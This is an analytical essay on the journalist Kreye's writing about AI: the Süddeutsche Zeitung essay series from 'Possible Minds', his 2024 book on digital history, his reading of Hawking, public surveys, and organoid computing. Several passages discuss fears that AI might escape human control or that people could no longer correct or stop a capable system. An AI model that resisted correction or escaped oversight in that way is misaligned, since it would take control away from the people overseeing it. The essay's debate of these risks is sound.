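In his opening essay, Kreye argues that the possibilities of AI exceed even scientists' imagination, and that the sciences and humanities must therefore think together about machines that learn and decide on their own. He supports this mostly with an evening in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Brockman had invited a large group to a theatre and then to dinner. The speakers had five minutes each. The anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson called for a revival of systems theory, the psychologist Alison Gopnik said that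 four-year-olds were still ahead of any AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark compared AI to a missile that humans must steer precisely. Kreye was impressed by how well the disciplines knew one another, "hugs and gossip included". The scene is charming but gives his argument little support, since it shows only that the guests got along.

The essays came from *Possible Minds*, a collection by twenty-five authors that Brockman had edited and Penguin had just published. Brockman was a literary agent, and the paper was giving his new book months of publicity. To balance this, it promised replies from German and European thinkers.

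Brockman's own contribution went back to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. The composer John Cage had once handed Brockman Wiener's book on the subject at a dinner. Wiener had warned as early as 1950 about the commercial exploitation of the new control technologies. Brockman quotes the historian George Dyson, who summarized Wiener's warning as being about people being treated like machines, more than about machines becoming like people.

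Sarah Spiekermann, who heads an institute for information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, raised a similar worry in the third part, on 23 March. The Süddeutsche Zeitung headlined her reply "The human being: an error". She finds that the developers have a poor picture of people. Programmers joke about the "dümmster anzunehmender User", the stupidest user imaginable, and a former head of Google's car project had called the human driver the last "bug" in the system.

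She argues that this matters because engineers have to decide how to divide control between person and machine, which scholars in the humanities would call a distribution of power. A designer who thinks people are irrational will build devices that push them towards "correct" behaviour. She imagines a severely overweight man whose insurer lowers his premium if Amazon's voice assistant orders him only vegetables. She counters with research by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, which suggests that people make many small errors but are on the whole very good at judging real situations and cooperating. She would allow such nudging only when the user asks for it.

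Spiekermann then traces the low opinion of humanity through the churches' talk of sin and the work of Hobbes and Locke, and says that powerful institutions gladly adopted it because it justified managing people. Her history is brief, and she gives little evidence that a designer's philosophy, rather than cost or liability, decides who gets the off switch. Still, her essay uses the history of ideas to question a technical decision, as Kreye had asked. It also conflicts with his article of the previous November, which compared brains and computers by their connections and power consumption. She thinks such comparisons mainly reflect the technology of the day, as when people in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries described human beings as clocks and organs.

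Edge's list of the series has eleven guest essays from the book, published between 20 March and 23 September. Judging by their headlines and introductory lines, about half express worry. Ramakrishnan wrote that the loss of human control had long since begun, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett that people must act or lose control. The computer scientist Anca Dragan warned of catastrophic consequences when powerful systems operate in a world without clear rules. Danny Hillis, the computer builder whose machine Kreye had heard about at MIT, worried about states and corporations, which he regarded as superintelligences already acting against people's interests.

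The others were calmer or doubted the machines' abilities. Gopnik repeated her case for four-year-olds, and the historian Peter Galison argued that algorithms need human judgement. Judea Pearl, a pioneer of the mathematics of cause and effect, thought that learning systems their own makers don't understand usually give correct results but lead into a trap, so he belongs to neither group.

Sceptics and worriers therefore got a similar number of essays, but the fear that AI might escape human control and destroy humanity got much less space. The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked this fear in the first guest essay, telling readers not to be afraid of almighty machines. The list doesn't include Tegmark, Tallinn or the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three contributors to *Possible Minds* known for taking the fear seriously. The list may be incomplete, since it also lacks the geneticist George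 Church and the art historian Caroline Jones, whom Kreye had mentioned when he announced the essays. If it is complete, the SZ published Pinker's rebuttal but no essay making the case he was rebutting.

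## What has he written about AI since giving up the editorship?

From the autumn of 2020 on, Edge calls Kreye editor-at-large, an American title for a senior journalist who runs no department and largely chooses his own subjects. The Munich conference DLD also uses the title, and introduces him as a correspondent who followed digital life from a subculture of the 1980s to a force in politics and society. He tells the same story in *Der Geist aus der Maschine*, which the Munich publisher Heyne released in 2024 with the subtitle "a superfast human history of the digital universe".

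### A human history of the digital world

The book has 24 chapters, and Kreye named the early ones after periods of human history. His visit to MIT comes under "Hunters and Gatherers" and the San Francisco rave under "Digital Antiquity". He has the Middle Ages begin with the World Wide Web, credits the Renaissance to a circle of new intellectuals, and equates the industrial revolution with the rise of Amazon. He follows the scheme less closely after the ninth chapter, "Colonialism", and later titles include "Nazis", "Sabotage" and "The Facebook Papers".

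Kreye means the titles fairly seriously. He writes in the preface that the digital world mirrors the real one, down to the phases of its history. He later argues that people can face AI calmly because so much in the history of digital society resembles or repeats what came before. It therefore matters to his argument whether the parallels are sound.

His main example is the East India Company, the British trading company that conquered much of India. Around 1800 it commanded 200,000 soldiers, more than the Crown did. He writes that the Crown then stepped in, mainly with laws, and he thinks Silicon Valley has reached a similar point. But Parliament passed its first major law to control the company in 1773, when the company was close to bankruptcy and needed a loan, and the Crown took over the government of India only in 1858, after a great rebellion. In both cases the state acted because the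 company was in trouble. If the parallel holds, the lesson is gloomier than the one he draws, because governments may wait for a disaster before they take on the technology companies.

He also calls the digital industry richer, and therefore more powerful, than the nation it operates from. He compares the 1.4 trillion dollars that Amazon, Apple, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together took in during 2021 with the American military's 2022 budget of 766 billion. But the military budget is only part of the federal budget. The federal government took in about four trillion dollars in 2021, and its power also includes the ability to make laws.

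Kreye dates the beginning of the digital society to the fall of the Berlin Wall. During the Cold War, he argues in the first chapter, governments paid for basic research and could wait a long time for results. Afterwards the money came from corporations and investors, who could not wait as long, and many scientists began looking for an idea that would let them list a company on the stock exchange. The 1994 bankruptcy of Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company that had depended on the Pentagon, supports his account. But the Pentagon's research agency had already cut its AI spending deeply in 1987, mainly because the results were disappointing, so the end of the Cold War probably sped up a change that had started earlier.

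### Six chapters on AI

AI is the main subject of six chapters (the ninth, the eleventh and the last four), which fill a little over a quarter of the book. Kreye gives somewhat more space to social networks and the political damage he attributes to them, and the longest chapter is about Elon Musk's rise and his takeover of Twitter.

He announces the ninth chapter with the claim that Germany invented "the new artificial intelligence" and then threw away its position as number two in the digital world. Germany contributed to the new AI but did not invent it. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student at the Technical University of Munich, worked out that neural networks had trouble learning from events many steps in the past because the signal that corrects their errors shrinks at every step back until it vanishes. In 1997 he and his former supervisor Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design that preserves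 the signal, called long short-term memory, which large technology companies later used for speech recognition and translation. But the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, came from researchers at Google in 2017, and much of the earlier work on training neural networks came from the United States and Canada.

In the eleventh chapter, "Automation", Kreye writes that the debate about AI split into euphoric and apocalyptic camps twenty years before the boom and took on religious traits that it has never lost. This extends his 2018 comparison of the two camps to the Book of Revelation. The timing of the split fits the exchange between Ray Kurzweil, who published his hopes for "spiritual machines" in 1999, and Bill Joy, who answered with his warning the following year.

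The two attitudes are older than that, however, and often occur in the same person. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Researchers still combine hope and alarm. In the autumn of 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These respondents belong to neither of Kreye's camps. His description fits the loudest speakers in the debate better than it fits researchers in general, and a prediction made in a prophetic tone may still be true.

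The last four chapters cover the years since AI left the laboratory. The first returns to AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, whom Kreye presents as the first person to encounter AI as a being. He then describes AI's arrival in everyday life as its "iPhone moment". The next chapter is called "Superintelligence". According to its summary, AI became the new operating system of the world although it produced a lot of nonsense. The final chapter is about machines that recognise feelings, the struggle for control of AI, and Europe's declaration that it is the centre of a "digital humanism", roughly the idea that technology should serve human dignity and self-government.

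### A sceptic's vocabulary

Kreye chose a remark by the linguist Emily Bender as one of the book's three epigraphs. She thinks the debate would be much clearer if people said "automation" instead of "artificial intelligence". He seems to agree, since he blames the term for starting the "mystification of a technology". But another epigraph is David Bowie's description of the internet as an alien life form, and in the first chapter Kreye writes of a "new life form" in the silicon hearts of the machines. He calls the digital world the fourth big bang of the human mind, after fire, printing and electricity.

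Some of his technical explanations add to the mystery. He calls Marvin Minsky's SNARC the first machine to develop something like behaviour, although he concedes that this may be only an impression. The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter had already built small robots in Bristol in the late 1940s that steered towards light and found their way around obstacles. Kreye also says that AI systems are the first machines to follow the rules of computer science instead of the laws of physics, but every computer follows both.

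He then writes that modern neural networks consist of 100 billion artificial neurons. He probably meant parameters, the adjustable numbers that mostly set the strength of the connections between neurons. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and far fewer neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a reader could easily conclude from the mistake that engineers had built something of the same size.

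### Why he sees no need for fear

Kreye sets out his position on risk in the preface, starting with surveys by the Pew Research Center and the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation. Almost half of Germans fear AI, he writes, as do more than half of Americans, up from a third three years earlier. They worry about losing control, losing their jobs, growing injustice, false news, digital attacks and autonomous weapons. He considers these fears justified because digital technology has been making all these problems worse for some time. He says the end of humanity is the least of people's worries, although a few AI pioneers predict it as if AI were a monster or a meteorite.

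He then attributes the fears partly to "future shock", a phrase the American writer Alvin Toffler made famous in 1970 for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly. Kreye says nobody knows whether AI will harm humanity or help it overcome disease and the climate crisis, but he is certain that no one needs to be afraid. He thinks people have gained enough experience with the new technologies over thirty years to lose their fear and sharpen their caution.

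The survey figures are weaker than he makes them sound. In 2023, 52 percent of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. But people can be more concerned than excited without being afraid. Extinction is not always at the bottom of the list either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI could threaten the future of civilisation. People may well think more often about their jobs, but no survey of the public can show how likely a catastrophe is.

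The concrete fears and horror scenarios that Kreye separates also overlap. Loss of control is first on his list of concrete fears, and many of the researchers who warn of extinction have the same worry, that people might no longer be able to correct or stop a very capable system. Kreye may have meant only the ordinary feeling of being at the mercy of technology, but even then the two worries differ mainly in scale.

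The harder problem is that he claims not to know how AI will turn out but also claims to know that there is nothing to fear. If nobody knows whether a technology will do great harm, some fear of it seems reasonable. Kreye's best reply would be that he is talking about a state of mind, not estimating the danger. Frightened people may panic or give up instead of taking precautions, and one can recommend caution without knowing how great the danger is. His closing wish to take away fear and sharpen caution supports this reading. But he has already called several of the fears justified. He also uses *Angst* and *Furcht* interchangeably, though German can distinguish the first, a general dread, from the second, the fear of something in particular.

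The reply also depends on how well people learn from experience, and his own chapters are discouraging on this point. He writes that Mark Zuckerberg had long since lost control of the "infernal machine" he had built in Facebook, and that its algorithms fuelled a genocide in Southeast Asia. In Myanmar, the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country from August 2017 onwards. Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its service to incite violence there. Society learned something from this, but only after the killing. Such learning can help with disinformation or unemployment, where governments and companies can correct a mistake and try again. It is much less reassuring about a mistake that nobody could reverse, the kind the pessimists have in mind.

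Kreye also thinks humanity is not entering the new phase unprepared, because AI dates from the 1950s and models that act independently and produce text, images and video have existed for more than ten years. Ten years is a generous estimate even for the forerunners of these models, and few people outside the field had used any of them before 2022. Familiarity with a technology can also be little help, as he shows in the first chapter by quoting the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had worked with computer networks for years but in 1995 dismissed online shopping, remote work and electronic books in Newsweek. Kreye tells the story to embarrass sceptics of the internet, but it is a warning to anyone who is certain where a technology will lead, including those who are certain it is nothing to fear.

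### Hawking again

Kreye believes that most problems with technology come from misunderstandings. The first of his two examples is the slogan "Information wants to be free", which people took as a demand that information should cost nothing. He says this deprived whole industries, above all culture, of their livelihood. Stewart Brand's original remark, at a hackers' conference in 1984, was that information wants to be expensive because it is so valuable, but also free because distributing it keeps getting cheaper, and that these two tendencies conflict. The correction is useful but counts against Kreye's point, because if falling costs were driving the change, newspapers and record companies would have lost money even if everybody had quoted Brand correctly.

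His second example is Stephen Hawking, whom he had already defended in 2018. Kreye says the press usually quoted Hawking as if he had warned of humanity's imminent end, when he was stating the scientific principle that nothing is certain until somebody has proved it. Kreye quotes Hawking's November 2017 speech at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Hawking said there that success in creating AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation, and that "we just don't know".

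Kreye quotes Hawking fairly, though his German is, if anything, darker than the original. Hawking said that AI could "conceivably" destroy us and bring "great disruption to our economy". Kreye omits "conceivably" and writes of AI permanently destroying the economic system.

Before the speech, Hawking had told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He said it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and would be superseded. He also said that the simple forms of AI developed so far had proved very useful, and he depended on one himself, the software that predicted his words as he wrote.

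Kreye is right that Hawking did not announce an imminent end. Hawking gave no date, and he said "could", which leaves room for doubt. But he had described a specific way AI might replace humanity, which is much more than a reminder that science requires proof. Even in Lisbon he treated uncertainty as a reason to prepare, saying that AI could be the worst event in history unless people learned to prepare for the risks and avoid them. Kreye quotes this warning too, and it fits Kreye's call for caution much better than his assurance that there is nothing to fear.

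### What changed after 2018

In his prize-winning article of November 2018, Kreye had dismissed both the superhuman and the apocalypse as unrealistic. In 2024 he wrote that AI could now act independently and was reaching into every corner of human life, and that nobody knew whether it would do harm. He also admitted that the speed of the boom impressed even longtime observers of the digital world.

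His advice stayed the same, but his reasons for it changed. In 2018 he was calm mostly because of what machines could not do, whereas by 2024 he was relying on what people had learned. The later argument is more durable because a better machine does not refute it, but in making it he gives up his earlier assurance that the machines themselves would remain harmless.

### Companies, governments and women

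Kreye is much harder on the companies than on the technology. He writes in the preface that other companies had also built programs people could talk to, but that only OpenAI did not care that such programs were too immature for mass distribution. Google had indeed kept a similar system from the general public, but Meta had been less careful. It opened a chatbot to Americans in August 2022, and that November, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, it released Galactica, a model for scientific writing that it withdrew after three days because it invented facts. OpenAI differed in that its program, though immature, was good enough for people to keep using it.

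He describes the digital society as the triumph of a very small group of men who piled up more wealth than anyone in history. He mentions first steps towards regulation by the executive in the United States and by lawmakers in Europe, and some resistance among users, but recommends no particular law. He probably had in mind President Biden's October 2023 order on AI and the European Union's AI Act, which among other things restricts software that reads emotions at work and in schools. Donald Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

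Kreye also explains why he mostly uses the generic masculine, the German practice of using the masculine form for a mixed group. Many German writers now avoid it, but he says it reflects the reality of technology and science. In his view, women are only slowly getting leading parts in this history, most of them as whistleblowers, like Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal documents, or as critics, like Timnit Gebru. He counts the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Rosalind Picard and Elisabeth André as pioneers, but as exceptions. It is an odd argument, because a grammatical form that hides women cannot show how few of them there were. Gebru, whom he lists as a critic, is also a computer scientist who did important research on bias in face recognition. Kreye also often departs from the generic masculine himself, repeatedly writing "Wissenschaftlerinnen und Wissenschaftler" (women scientists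 and men scientists) when he describes the Media Lab.

### Living neurons

While writing the preface, Kreye was preparing to visit a laboratory on Lake Geneva where scientists were developing an AI that would run on a network of human cells. He also planned to see a professor in Munich who makes synthetic DNA for storing data. The laboratory almost certainly belonged to FinalSpark, a company in Vevey, since Kreye discussed the company's work with its chief executive, Fred Jordan, in a DLD session in Munich in January 2025 titled "Organoid Computing: Can Nature Save AI?"

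An organoid is a small clump of tissue grown from stem cells. FinalSpark grows clumps of about 10,000 human neurons and places them on electrodes, which send electrical pulses into the tissue and record how the neurons respond. The researchers try to train the neurons by rewarding some responses, for instance with dopamine. The attraction is that living neurons, according to the company, need about a million times less energy than digital processors. Kreye had made much the same comparison between brains and supercomputers in 2018.

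He described an AI running on human cells, but the research was still well short of that. The organoids lived for about a hundred days at best, and researchers were still trying to teach them very simple responses. If the method succeeds, it will weaken two arguments he made in 2018. Energy would no longer be much of an obstacle to building something like a brain, and philosophers who deny that computers can be conscious because they are not alive could not make that argument about a processor made of human neurons.
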